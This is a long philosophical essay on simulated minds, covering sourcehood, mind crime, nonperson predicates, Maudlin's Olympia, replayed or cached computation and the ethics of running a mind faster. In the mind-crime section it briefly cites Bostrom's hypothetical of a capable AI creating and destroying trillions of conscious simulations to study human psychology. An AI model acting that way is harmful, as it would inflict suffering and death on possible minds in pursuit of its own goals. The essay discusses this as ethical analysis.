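Suppose a computer predicts the omelette that John, a cook, makes one morning, and the prediction is kept in a safe. Someone he cooks for opens the safe and sees that the prediction was right. They might tell John that his thoughts and feelings that morning had no influence on his choice, because the computer used only data from the night before. Krumm and Müller reply that this claim would be unjustified if the computer had to represent those thoughts and feelings to make its prediction.

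Sourcehood is a stronger claim than irreducibility. Both imply that no large speedup is possible, but sourcehood also rules out some slow methods. For example, it rules out a program that takes a thousand years to correctly predict each of John's breakfasts without ever representing anything like his memories, which irreducibility allows.

Krumm and Müller state their conjecture in terms of Turing machines, simple mathematical models of computers that read and write symbols on tapes. A universal Turing machine can reproduce the output of any other machine once it has a description of that machine. In *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023), the latest version of their work, they conjecture that whenever a universal machine reproduces the output of any machine T in a large class, then for most inputs it contains, at suitable moments and in a suitable form, exact copies of the states T goes through.

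Textbook universal machines behave this way. Such a machine keeps a list of T's rules, a copy of T's tape and T's current internal state. It finds the rule that applies, updates the copy and starts again, so anyone who knows the layout can read T's state from the machine's tape after each cycle. The conjecture is that every universal machine does something similar, which is much harder to establish.

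The conjecture can't hold for every machine T. For example, a machine might compute an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise its description and stop at once, giving the same output. The conjecture therefore covers only a large class of machines, which should leave out the trivial and the extremely wasteful ones. Krumm and Müller don't define the class exactly.

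The phrase "in a suitable form" is harder to make precise. The definition has to specify which procedures may read T's state from the universal machine's state. If the only permitted procedure is to copy the state unchanged, the definition is too strict, because even the textbook machine arranges its tape differently from T. If any computable procedure is permitted, the definition is far too broad. A reading procedure could take the number from a machine that only counts steps, run T for that many steps and report the result, so the counter would qualify as a simulation of every machine. By the same standard, a wall clock would be simulating Ada if the operator did all of Ada's calculations while reading it.

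Krumm and Müller show that limiting the time allowed for reading, much as Zwirn and Delahaye do in their definition of irreducibility, doesn't solve the problem. The limit must give a procedure at least enough time to read the whole tape. If the counter makes one mark per step, it has made a million marks after a million steps, and the time needed to read them is also enough to run T for about a million steps.

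A time limit can also exclude machines that do run T. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates T step by step but keeps T's work tape encrypted. It decrypts only the cell it needs, using bits that take exponentially long to compute, then re-encrypts it. T's full history is present in the machine, but no quick procedure could recover it. They offer this as an informal argument that rests on several assumptions, not as a proof.

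In their final attempt, Krumm and Müller drop speed as the criterion and require the reading procedure to preserve structure. If two states of T are close, the states of the universal machine that represent them should also be close. The counter fails this test, because changing one symbol in T's state can require a completely different count. The encrypted machine seems to pass, since changing one symbol on T's tape changes only the matching encrypted symbol. But Krumm and Müller have no rigorous definition of "close", and they leave the conjecture unsettled.

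Proving the conjecture would still not protect Ada from every kind of prediction. The conjecture is about universal machines that reproduce outputs exactly, for most inputs. A predictor built for Ada alone doesn't have to be universal, and an operator may accept an answer that is usually right. The rule about Sunday phone calls is such a predictor, and it clearly contains no copy of her. Sourcehood would matter most to an operator who wanted to predict everything Ada would say and do across a wide range of situations.

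### Mind crime and nonperson predicates

Predicting how Ada would take terrible news creates somebody who suffers if the prediction needs an inner replica of her and premise 2 is true. If no replica is needed, the prediction hurts nobody. Nick Bostrom called this kind of wrong "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He worried that a very capable AI might create trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, expose them to various situations, and destroy them once they stopped being useful.

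In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a system looking for an accurate model of someone will consider many candidates and discard most of them. If the candidates are people, each one dies when the system discards it, so answering a single question could kill many people. For example, an operator who was unsure about some of Ada's synapses might run a million slightly different versions of her and keep only the one that behaved most like her.

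Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard, the nonperson predicate, that doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. It is a test applied to a program before anyone runs it, with two possible answers, "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person" (Yudkowsky, 2015, *Nonperson predicate*). The test may answer "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. Operators could use several tests together and run a program if any one of them cleared it.

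A test that always returned "Don't know" would be safe but useless. A useful test has to clear at least some complex programs that predict people well, and those are the hardest to judge. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial predicate to offer. The rule about Ada's Sunday calls is easy to clear, but an operator who takes premise 2 seriously could not clear a full emulation of her. A language model trained on all her letters and conversations would be somewhere between the two. It might contain nothing like Ada's mind and still, for all anyone knows, have some experiences of its own.

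The model's answers wouldn't settle whether it is conscious. Yudkowsky notes that an accurate model of him, asked whether it was conscious, would produce the answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, but Block's table would print the same words. A test therefore has to examine how a program works. Krumm and Müller's encrypted machine shows that this may be difficult, because a program could run a mind in a form that no inspector could recognise. A cautious predicate would return "Don't know" for any program it couldn't interpret, which might include most large neural networks.

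Making the model more abstract is not a reliable way to keep it from being conscious. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows whether a program that deals in probabilities and broad categories, and leaves out most of the detail, could be conscious. What the programmer labels an abstraction is still a working part of the program, and the parts may interact in whatever way consciousness requires. He also questions whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can be sentient.

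A predicate for persons may be the wrong test. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that personhood might be a matter of degree, and said he cared about dogs too, though less than about people. A dog is not a person in most senses of the word, but it can suffer. A simplified model of Ada might lack her memories and her sense of self but still feel distress. An operator who wanted to avoid causing suffering would therefore need a test for sentience.

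The LessWrong contributor butnaru points out that the test, a nonperson predicate, must not itself harm a mind ("mind crime") while evaluating a program. This rules out the most direct method, running the model for a while and looking for signs of distress, because if the model is conscious, even a second may be long enough for it to feel something. The operator would have to judge the program from its structure alone, and nobody yet knows which structures to look for.

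## Thought experiments on cached, replayed and skipped steps

An operator who wants to judge from a program's structure whether running it would hurt anyone has to know which features of that structure matter. Philosophers and programmers have tried to identify them by imagining a simulated person and changing how the computer runs the simulation, one feature at a time. In an ordinary run of Ada's afternoon, the computer calculates each of 216 million states from the one before. Anyone who accepts premise 2 will say that she experiences that afternoon. It is harder to say how much of this procedure an operator can remove before Ada no longer experiences the afternoon, even if the run still ends in the same six o'clock state.

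### Optimised programs and Hashlife worlds

In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr starts with a mild change. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, may merge some rules or skip updates that would have no effect, such as updates to a large empty region. Regehr thinks a simulated person couldn't notice, because a correct compiler doesn't change the program's results.

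Regehr next takes an example from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which conscious beings live in a Game of Life world run by Hashlife. Life can carry out any computation, so if a computer can simulate a conscious being, some Life pattern contains one. Hashlife works on different parts of the grid at different simulated times, so two cells n places apart can be up to n steps apart in simulated time. It also jumps ahead by looking up stored results. Regehr concludes that the inhabitants couldn't feel any of this either, since the rules of their world are the same.

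He is right that the inhabitants couldn't report it. Hashlife produces the same states as an ordinary run, and an inhabitant would have to be in a different state to remark that the last minute had felt strange. But this doesn't show that anyone lived through the skipped minute, because a person with a perfect memory of it would say the same things whether or not they had lived through it.

Hashlife would probably compute nearly all of a simulated person's brain activity, because it skips computation only for exact repeats, and a brain's detailed states rarely repeat. It would, however, compute that activity in fragments and out of order.

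Regehr then imagines a simulated universe that provably runs down to a known, lifeless end state. The program could replace the first state with the last and finish at once. Regehr thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree, but the more important difference is that Hashlife computes each distinct piece of history at least once, while the jump to the end computes none of it. One of his readers made the related point that a program that skips to the end gives us no way to find out what happened in between.

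Time Warp has the opposite problem. It lets processors run ahead and undo their work when a late message arrives, so it computes too much. Regehr points out that nothing limits how far ahead a processor can run. A simulated person might suffer a painful injury, return to an earlier state and suffer it again. Another might die, come back to life after a rollback and survive the second time.

If premise 2 is true, the discarded injury hurts, because the machine ran those steps at full fidelity, even though no later state includes a memory of them. Very short rollbacks may be harmless, however. Tononi and Koch (2014) suggest in *Consciousness* that a single human experience lasts about a hundred milliseconds, which is 1,000 of Ada's steps. If so, a rollback of 19 milliseconds may discard too few steps to contain an experience.

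The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a case, invented by his former student Andy Drucker, in which the run is complete but nobody can read it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose Ada's program runs encrypted in this way and the only key is in another galaxy. To anyone nearby, the computer seems to turn one meaningless string into another. Aaronson asks whether the computer would still be producing her consciousness.

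Functionalists have little reason to say no. The computer carries out the encrypted program one logical operation at a time, so each encrypted bit still depends on the same bits as it would without encryption. The operator can no longer read Ada's states, but the states still affect each other in the same way.

### Reading some or all of the steps from storage

Suppose the operator has already simulated the afternoon once and saved every state. On the second run, the computer tosses a coin before each step. It calculates the next state if the coin lands heads and reads that state from storage if the coin lands tails. The computer's working memory goes through the same sequence of states whichever way the coins land.

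The computer would calculate about 108 million of the afternoon's steps, in unbroken stretches averaging two steps each. The longest stretch would probably be about 27 steps, or 2.7 milliseconds. If an experience needs a hundred milliseconds of unbroken calculation, Ada would have no experiences that afternoon. If the computer instead read only one step in a million, the breaks would come about 100 seconds apart, and nearly all the hundred-millisecond stretches would be intact. Nobody has a principled way to say where between these two rates her experience would stop.

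It also matters how the computer finds the stored state. A recording is indexed by time, so at the afternoon's 100-millionth step the computer loads the 100-millionth stored state, regardless of what was in memory just before. A memoising program looks up the current state to find its successor, and calculates the successor if it finds no match. If an operator altered the simulation so that Ada stubbed her toe, the memoising program would calculate her reaction, but the recording would continue unchanged.

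This is a difference in counterfactual structure, meaning what a system would have done had its state or input been different. Using lookup tables doesn't destroy that structure. A table with four rows does the same job as a logic gate with two inputs, so a computer that used such tables in place of all its gates could still run Ada in the ordinary way.

A full replay reads every step from storage. If each neuron is stored as ten 32-bit numbers and synapses are left out, each of Ada's states takes up 3.4 trillion bytes, and the whole afternoon takes up about 7.4 × 10^20 bytes. The online essay *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes recording and replaying a simulated mind and its surroundings. Its author tentatively thinks a replay would be conscious, because the computer's memory goes through the same states for the same lengths of time.

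An obvious reply is that the replay leaves out the update rule. The essay considers also recording the computer's transistors as they apply the rule, then replaying the whole record on a larger computer. But this only produces a more detailed recording, because each transistor's state still comes from storage rather than from the other transistors.

If loading the states is enough for consciousness, it is hard to say what the loading adds, since all 216 million states are already on the disk. An operator who wanted Ada at six could load just the last one. The essay's author can barely imagine someone being conscious on an idle disk, and finds it even harder to believe if the states are on disks in different galaxies.

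### States scattered or never computed

*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) summarises a similar story about living neurons from Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*. Scientists stretch the connections in a brain until the delays become a problem. They cut the connections and give each neuron a cartridge that stimulates it exactly when its neighbours would have. Finally, they scatter the neurons across the universe. Every neuron still fires on time, so the experience should continue if the pattern of firing is all that matters, a conclusion Zuboff took to be absurd.

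Maudlin replies that the neurons no longer form the same system. Before the cut, neuron B wouldn't have fired if neuron A hadn't, but with the cartridges in place, B fires whatever A does. In Nolte and colleagues' simulated cortex, an extra spike no longer changed the course of the whole network's activity once each neuron received a recording of its inputs. The two versions would have behaved identically without the extra spike, so counterfactual structure has measurable effects, but only when something disturbs the system.

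In Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, a man runs a software copy of himself, computing its moments in a scrambled order across scattered machines. The copy notices no difference. The man comes to believe that a mind can assemble itself from states spread anywhere in the universe, like dust, with no computer to connect them. His experiment can't support this, because the copy's report of what it noticed is part of its states, which are the same in any order.

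To produce states out of order, a computer normally needs an earlier run or a shortcut. *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a story by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, imagines a method that needs neither. A djinn wants a man to suffer, and simulates him as a quantum system, at first one step at a time. Then it rewrites the man's state as a sum of states with definite energies:

ψ(t) = Σ c_k × e^(−iE_k t/ħ) × φ_k

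Here φ_k is a state with energy E_k, c_k is a fixed number giving its share of the starting state, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Over time, each term only rotates, independently of the others. Once the djinn has found the energies and shares, it can calculate the man's state at any time t without calculating his earlier states.

This method is not a shortcut for a system as large as the man. Finding the energies usually takes about N³ operations for a state of N numbers, while one ordinary step takes at most about N². The djinn would save effort only if it wanted more than about N steps, and in the story N has more than 10^29 digits. But the method does in principle bypass the mind's history, and premise 1 has to rule out such methods even if they are slow.

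The djinn wonders when the suffering happens. If it computes only a tenth of the moments, does the man suffer a tenth as much? Is computing one moment enough if the man remembers suffering? The pain might arise while the djinn is finding the energies, or as soon as it chooses the starting state and the equation. But if choosing them is enough, the djinn would also create great happiness just by imagining a slightly different starting state.

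Regehr accepts something close to this. Of the explanations he considers, he prefers the physicist Max Tegmark's view that every mathematically describable system already exists. Ada's afternoon would then be as real as ours whether or not anybody simulated it, and a simulation would just be a way to look at it.

### Maudlin's machine with idle parts

Counterfactual structure looks like a good place to draw the line, because an ordinary run has it and a recording doesn't. Maudlin's paper is the best-known argument against this. His target is a set of three claims:

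- Running the right program through the right steps is enough to produce a given experience, such as a toothache.
- Only a system that is performing a nontrivial computation can have the experience.
- If two systems have exactly the same physical activity during some period, they have the same experiences during it.

He shows that they conflict by building a machine:

1. Klara is a clockwork computer whose program produces a toothache. Her memory is a series of water troughs, each of which stands for 1 when full and 0 when empty.
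2. The builder notes which troughs Klara uses during the toothache and lines them up in that order. If she returns to a trough, the builder puts another at the later place and joins the two with a pipe.
3. A simple arm now moves along the line and fills or empties each trough as Klara would have done. It would make the same movements whatever the troughs held, so it isn't performing a nontrivial computation and has no toothache.
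4. Beside each trough, the builder puts a copy of Klara with a block of wood jamming its gears, stopped at the stage she would have reached there. A chain joins the block to a float in the trough. If the water were at an unexpected level, the float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and this copy would take over from the arm.
5. The arm moves along the original troughs. The water is always at the expected level, so no float moves and no copy starts.

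The whole machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, would respond as Klara does to any contents of the troughs, so it is running Klara's program and should have a toothache. But only the arm is active, and the arm by itself has no toothache. The physical activity is the same with or without the jammed copies, so the three claims can't all be true.

Maudlin adds two variations to show how little it would take to end the toothache on the view he is attacking. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the teeth of each copy's gears, where it touches nothing. The metal would jam any copy that started, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactual structure. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would break if pulled. The toothache would stop at that moment, although nothing in the machine moves differently.

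Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the possible objection that changing the counterfactual structure changes the physical activity. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes where it would have gone after some other launches, but the ball still follows the same path for the same physical reasons.

He gives up the claim that running the right program is enough, but allows that a silicon brain, or even one made of water pipes, might be conscious. The logician Bruno Marchal, who has a similar argument about a filmed computation, keeps the link between computation and experience and instead gives up the claim that experience depends on physical activity. That leads towards Regehr's view that nobody needs to run anything.

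A memoising program that has stored Ada's afternoon is close to a working Olympia. The stored states correspond to the arm, and the unused code for calculating a new state to the jammed copies. The program is more active than a plain replay, because it must compare Ada's present state with a stored one at every step. But if Maudlin is right, the unused code can't give her an experience she would lack without it.

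### Replies to Maudlin

David Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that a computation specifies a pattern of causes and effects, and that anything with the right pattern has the corresponding mind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he responds to Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Under Chalmers's stricter test, an object runs a program only if each of the many components of the program's state matches a separate part of the object, and those parts would affect each other as the program specifies, even in situations that never arise.

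Ada's replay fails this test because her neurons' states at one step don't affect their states at the next. Olympia arguably fails it too. While the arm is moving, each trough changes because of how the builder set up the arm, not because of what the other troughs contain. The copies of Klara have the right internal workings, but they stand still. A functionalist can therefore deny that Olympia has the right pattern, even though she would give the right results for any input. This is a good reply, but the functionalist must then give up the idea that any machine running the right program is conscious. Maudlin finds a functionalism based on actual causes much more plausible than one based on programs.

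Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects Chalmers' appeal to what a system would do in situations that never arise. He argues that, for a fixed period and a known input, one can match the changing states of any open physical system to a program's states. If only what actually happens matters, a rock is then as good a candidate for running the simulation of Ada's afternoon as her computer is. Bishop concludes that computation can't explain experience. Chalmers' test avoids treating the rock and the computer alike by requiring more than a matching sequence of states, but it has to count some dispositions that nothing ever triggers.

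Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep dispositions without the idle machinery. On his account, computing consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing it, and whether there is a computation depends on the parts that change and what they are disposed to do. A system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, so the jammed copies of Klara are unnecessary.

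*Olympia and Other O-Machines* distinguishes machines differently, by where someone could intervene in them. In an ordinary computer, a change at any basic operation would alter what follows. A machine that only reproduces a prepared series of changes belongs with what Alan Turing called O-machines, which get some answers from an outside "oracle" without working them out. Olympia would still compute, but it would be a different kind of machine from the one in the functionalist's theory. *Conscious Computations* objects more simply that Maudlin confuses an algorithm, which is a general method, with the actual computations a machine performs when it uses one.

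The coin-tossing run is a harder test for these replies because it combines the two kinds of step. On Chalmers' account, only the steps the computer calculates, not those it reads, have the right causal pattern. If someone made Ada stub her toe during this run, the effect would last until the next tails, usually within a few ten-thousandths of a second. That looks too brief for the pattern of a human mind, although Chalmers' test doesn't specify a minimum duration.

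His account does give a clear reason to care how much the computer retrieves in each lookup. A memo table for whole-brain states would return all of Ada's next voltages at once, and no neuron would act on any other. If each neuron had its own table, indexed by its inputs, neurons would still influence one another. Causal functionalists could therefore accept extensive caching inside neurons but reject it for a whole brain.

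Klein's account deals better with the unused code, which it treats as irrelevant. It also allows each calculated step to be a computation regardless of what comes before and after it. But it explains only when computation happens, not how much of it an experience needs, so it can't settle whether anyone is conscious in the coin-tossing run.

Another case from the debate about Olympia is a problem for any account based on actual causes. The cells of a machine signal to each other with light, and a projector shines a recording of the same signals onto them. A cell's neighbours alone give it twice the light it needs to switch, and so does the projector. Photons of the same colour are identical, so nothing settles which ones switched the cell. This would be an ordinary run without the projector and a replay without the neighbours' light, but with both it isn't clear which it is.

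### Ada's afternoon retrieved from storage

Theories of consciousness have different implications for these cases partly because they tie consciousness to different things. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort the theories by the proposed basis of consciousness: behaviour, computation, a system's internal causal structure, the workings of a living organism, or an organism together with its environment.

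Suppose the operator ran Ada's day last week and saved every state. Today the operator restarts her from noon, but the computer loads the afternoon's states from storage, in order, and resumes calculating at six.

| View | Last week's computation | Today's retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism that requires causal structure | Ada has the afternoon | No experience |
| Functionalism about inputs and outputs | Ada has the afternoon, if her behaviour is right | Depends on what counts as an input |
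| Integrated information theory | Next to no experience | Next to no experience |
| Biological views | Probably no experience | Probably no experience |
| All mathematical structures exist | The afternoon exists anyway | The afternoon exists anyway |

If causal structure is necessary, the usual standard for a correct program is too weak for a simulated mind. A compiler that replaced the simulation of the afternoon with its stored result would then preserve the six o'clock state but remove everything Ada would have felt that afternoon. One of Regehr's suggestions, though not the one he prefers, is that programmers lack languages that treat self-awareness as an effect a compiler must not remove.

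A view based only on inputs and outputs is hard to apply to Ada because nothing enters or leaves her simulated world. Its supporters could treat the signals between her brain and her simulated body as the inputs and outputs. The replay then sends the right signals to her muscles, but it would send the same ones if the garden caught fire, so it fails if the test includes what she would have done in other circumstances. A memoising program that can calculate results it hasn't stored passes, as would a suitable version of Block's table.

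Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from a system's power to affect itself. Its measure, Φ, is roughly how much of this power disappears when you cut the system where the cut makes least difference. Tononi and Koch hold that a computer simulating a brain in full biophysical detail would experience next to nothing, because only the hardware has real causal power. They compare this to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. Tononi and Koch suspect the machine would amount to many tiny systems with very low Φ, because each transistor affects only a few others. On this view, it hardly matters whether the transistors are calculating Ada's next state or fetching it.

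The theory also conflicts with Maudlin's claim about idle parts. Tononi and Koch say that silent neurons contribute to experience because they could have fired, and so affect what the system's past and future states could be. If a drug or light prevented the same neurons from firing, they would stop contributing, even though their activity would be the same. Blocking the neurons is like putting Maudlin's piece of metal between the gears, which does make a difference on this theory.

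Biological views tie consciousness to the processes that keep an organism alive. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex and one of Chandaria's co-authors, has defended such a view against computational functionalism. Ada has at most a simulated metabolism, so on this view she probably felt nothing last week either. Harnad (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The causal topography of cognition*, arguing that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't have that structure merely by computing.

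If all mathematical structures exist, the operator can neither cause nor prevent Ada's afternoon. That removes the difference between retrieval and an ordinary run, so it gives no reason to prefer retrieval. One of Regehr's readers objected that even if every possible painful punch exists, we can't infer from that whether the punch someone has just thrown hurt.

On the view that requires causal structure, retrieving the afternoon hurts nobody, but a computer had to calculate the afternoon before it could be retrieved. If it included an hour of terror, last week's run produced that terror, and whoever ordered the run is responsible for it, even if they only meant to make a recording. Replaying the recording a thousand times adds no more terror. Ada's memory at six is also more accurate than one made up by an operator would be, since someone did live through that afternoon, though a week earlier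 than she believes.

Recalculating the afternoon is different from retrieving it from storage. In 2006 Nick Bostrom argued that two identical brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If he is right, recalculating the hour of terror produces a second hour of terror; otherwise, recalculating it would be as harmless as retrieving it.

### What intuitions about these cases can establish

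Asking Ada doesn't help us decide between these verdicts, because she ends the afternoon in the same state after a full run, a coin-tossing run or a replay, and so gives the same account of it. We have to rely on arguments and on intuitions about cases, and some of those intuitions deserve more weight than others.

Maudlin gives no weight to the feeling that clockwork or water pipes couldn't have a toothache, because it is equally hard to understand how electrical signals in neurons could produce one, and we know that they do. For the same reason, he finds it odd but not absurd that a computer might produce an experience even if it took a thousand years over each step and spent most of that time in pieces.

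Maudlin's argument shows that three claims are inconsistent, however ridiculous or reasonable Olympia's troughs and chains seem. To choose which claim to give up, he relies on the intuition that an object which touches nothing and does nothing can't affect a toothache. Many people share this intuition, but Tononi and Koch have a worked-out theory that contradicts it, so the intuition alone can't settle which claim is false.

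A series of small changes can lead from an ordinary run to an idle disk. Even if no single change seems to make a difference, this doesn't show that storing a simulated afternoon is equivalent to running it. Regehr added a note to his essay that the argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet eventually there is no heap. The cases show only that the boundary is hard to find or that experience fades by degrees.

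Experiments on brains could help, but only indirectly. If neurons are already silent, preventing them from firing doesn't change the rest of the brain's activity or what the person says, so no report could reveal whether the experience had changed. Tononi and Koch propose testing theories in cases where we can be fairly sure who is conscious, then extending the successful ones to harder cases. In such tests, a magnetic pulse produces a complex, widespread response in the cortex of people who are awake, and a simpler or more local one in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This result fits integrated information theory, but it also fits theories on which Ada was as conscious as anyone during her first afternoon.

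## Whether running a mind faster or pausing it has an ethical cost

When an operator speeds up or pauses Ada's simulation, the computer still calculates every step of her day in order, and only the timing of those steps by the operator's clock changes. If timing makes no difference to her experience, a fast or interrupted day is as good or bad for her as an ordinary one. Any harm then has to come from something else, such as a friend outside the computer growing old while she is paused.

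### Why Ada can't tell how fast she is running

Ada's kitchen clock, pulse and kettle speed up and slow down with her because they are part of the simulated state. To notice a change of speed, she would have to compare one of them with something that tracked time outside the simulation, and her world contains nothing that does.

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, states as a lemma that a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents can be arbitrarily slow, because the agents can only measure time against other events in the simulation, which slow down too. He imagines a wooden machine that carries out the computation by pressing Xs and Os into the sand of a huge beach. The machine might take a thousand years to simulate a tenth of a second.

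The lemma concerns what the agents can detect. It takes a further assumption to conclude that their experience is the same, and Salom relies on the claim that any two agents who behave alike have the same level of experience. Many functionalists would reject that claim because of machines like Block's, but they don't need it. They can use this invariance argument instead:

1. Ada's experience depends only on which states she goes through and how each one produces the next.
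2. Changing the speed changes neither of these.
3. So changing the speed doesn't change her experience.

Salom uses the lemma to argue that, if classical physics can explain consciousness, a brain has no more power to produce experience than the writing of a very long number. He takes this as a reason to think that classical physics can't explain consciousness, and he isn't trying to defend simulated minds. But the machine on the beach would seem just as unlikely to have a mind if it ran a million times faster, so its slowness isn't the reason it seems unlikely.

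Some theories conflict with the first step of the invariance argument because they tie experience to physical time. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2025) mentions one, defended by Ian Phillips, on which an experience that represents a temporal property must itself have that property. An experience of an hour-long headache would then have to last an hour. At a speed ratio of 100, an hour of Ada's life takes 36 clock seconds, so she couldn't have that experience. She would still say afterwards that her head had hurt for an hour.

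A theory might also require a particular physical rhythm. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that neurons firing together about 40 times per second might underlie visual awareness. At a ratio of 100, Ada's simulated neurons would do this 4,000 times per clock second. If the physical frequency matters, speeding her up might change or stop her experience. If only the neurons' timing relative to one another matters, her experience won't change.

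The estimate that a human experience lasts about a hundred milliseconds raises the same question. At a ratio of 100, a hundred milliseconds on the operator's clock covers ten seconds of Ada's life, long enough for her to sit down, sigh and open a book. It would be strange if all of that became a single experience because the computer was fast. If Ada is conscious, simulated time seems the more natural measure.

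### Counting an hour of pain

Suppose Ada has a headache from two to three every afternoon, which takes 36 million steps. The operator can measure the headache's length by clock time or by felt duration, meaning how long an experience seems to last to the one who has it. The two measures agree only at a ratio of 1.

| | One simulated day at a ratio of 1 | One simulated day at a ratio of 100 | One clock day at a ratio of 100 |
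|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time that passes | 24 hours | 14.4 minutes | 24 hours |
| Days that Ada lives | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Headache by clock time | 1 hour | 36 seconds | 1 hour |
| Headache by felt duration | 1 hour | 1 hour | 100 hours |

If welfare depends on clock time, running Ada's day 100 times faster makes her headache 99% less bad and everything she enjoys 99% less valuable. At that speed, a happy life of 80 years would contain only 292 days' worth of happiness. If welfare depends on felt duration, the day is as good or bad as before.

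The answers swap when the clock day stays fixed. Ada still has one hour of pain by clock time, but she has 100 hours by felt duration. A researcher who wants one day of data holds the simulated day fixed, while a company that keeps its computers busy around the clock holds the clock day fixed. We can't tell whether running Ada faster is worse for her without knowing which day the operator holds fixed.

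In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) measure the amount of experience by how long it feels. They hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) had already applied this idea to the distribution of resources in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they point out that a digital mind with more money could buy faster hardware and experience more life in each calendar year. They expect the extra life to grow almost in proportion to spending at low speeds, and more slowly as hardware approaches its technical limits.

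On this view, the money that buys one person an extra year might buy a fast emulation hundreds of subjective years. Shulman and Bostrom list speed as one of several ways digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They also point out that the benefit can go to someone who already exists, so it counts even for people who think we have no moral reason to create new happy beings.

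The choice of measure also affects who needs help first. In a passage that appears in *Sentience and clock speed*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky ask whether a fast AI's pain is more urgent than a human's, because the AI suffers for longer during each second of delay. If help takes ten minutes to arrive, a human has ten more minutes of pain, but Ada has 16 hours and 40 minutes of it if she experiences time 100 times as fast. Her operator, unlike most doctors, can pause her until the remedy is ready.

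### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen argues that felt duration doesn't matter in itself. If two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer isn't worse for that reason. He distinguishes felt duration from judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed. Someone who has six minutes of pain but always believes it was five is no better off for her mistake. So if felt duration matters, it must be a feature of the experience itself, and Mogensen considers two theories of what that feature is.

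Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips offer a cognitivist theory of why time seems to slow down in an emergency. They suggest that people's thoughts speed up, so events around them seem slow by comparison. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the theory plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to other events. Faster thoughts might make the pain more intense, but that would be a separate effect.

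The theory gives no reason for Ada's day to feel different when the simulation runs faster, since her thoughts and her kettle speed up together. This fits the invariance argument, but it doesn't settle whether a bad hour is equally bad if it feels the same to her but takes only 36 seconds outside the simulation.

In Carla Merino-Rajme's quantum theory, how long an experience feels depends on the number of separate frames in it. Some experiments suggest that the brain updates conscious vision at intervals instead of continuously. Michael Herzog and colleagues, for example, found evidence of processing windows about 450 milliseconds long. If Ada's experience has frames of that length, her headache takes up 8,000 of them at any speed, so under this theory too it would feel equally long.

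Mogensen then asks why the number of frames should matter. A mind whose experience was continuous could have just as bad a headache, but there would be no sensible number of frames to count. If each unbroken stretch of consciousness counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second of it. He considers two possible explanations of why more frames might still be worse for minds like ours:

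- Shorter frames could reveal peaks of pain that longer frames average out. If badness is the square of intensity, a minute at intensity 2 and a minute at intensity 8 add up to 4 + 64 = 68, whereas two minutes at the average of 5 add up to only 50. But this doesn't apply to a steady pain.
- Pain might come in brief bursts with unconscious gaps between them. More frames per second could then mean shorter gaps and more pain overall. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, closing the gaps can make the pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad.

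If pain came in bursts of 40 milliseconds with gaps of 60, no speedup could make a clock hour of pain more than 2.5 times worse. A millionfold speedup could make it a million times worse only if we were in pain for about a millionth of what we ordinarily call an hour of pain. Mogensen adds that this explanation doesn't support the view that felt duration matters anyway, because the pain would get worse by filling more clock time.

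Gaps in the computation raise a problem for measuring Ada's pain by clock time. A reader of Mogensen's own summary of the paper, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between rounds of signals without slowing the signals themselves. The reader thought this wait should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness.

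Suppose the computer needs one microsecond to calculate each of Ada's steps. At a ratio of 100, it starts the next step immediately. At a ratio of 1, it waits 99 microseconds first. In both cases, it spends 36 seconds calculating her headache. If the waiting doesn't count, the headache is equally bad at both speeds, even when measured by clock time. The two measures would still give different results if the operator sped Ada up with faster components instead of shorter waits.

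### The simulated life of Simone

Many people find felt duration most convincing when they imagine one simulation running at several speeds. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes in Simone's nervous system record all its activity from birth. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences, so it seems their lives must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

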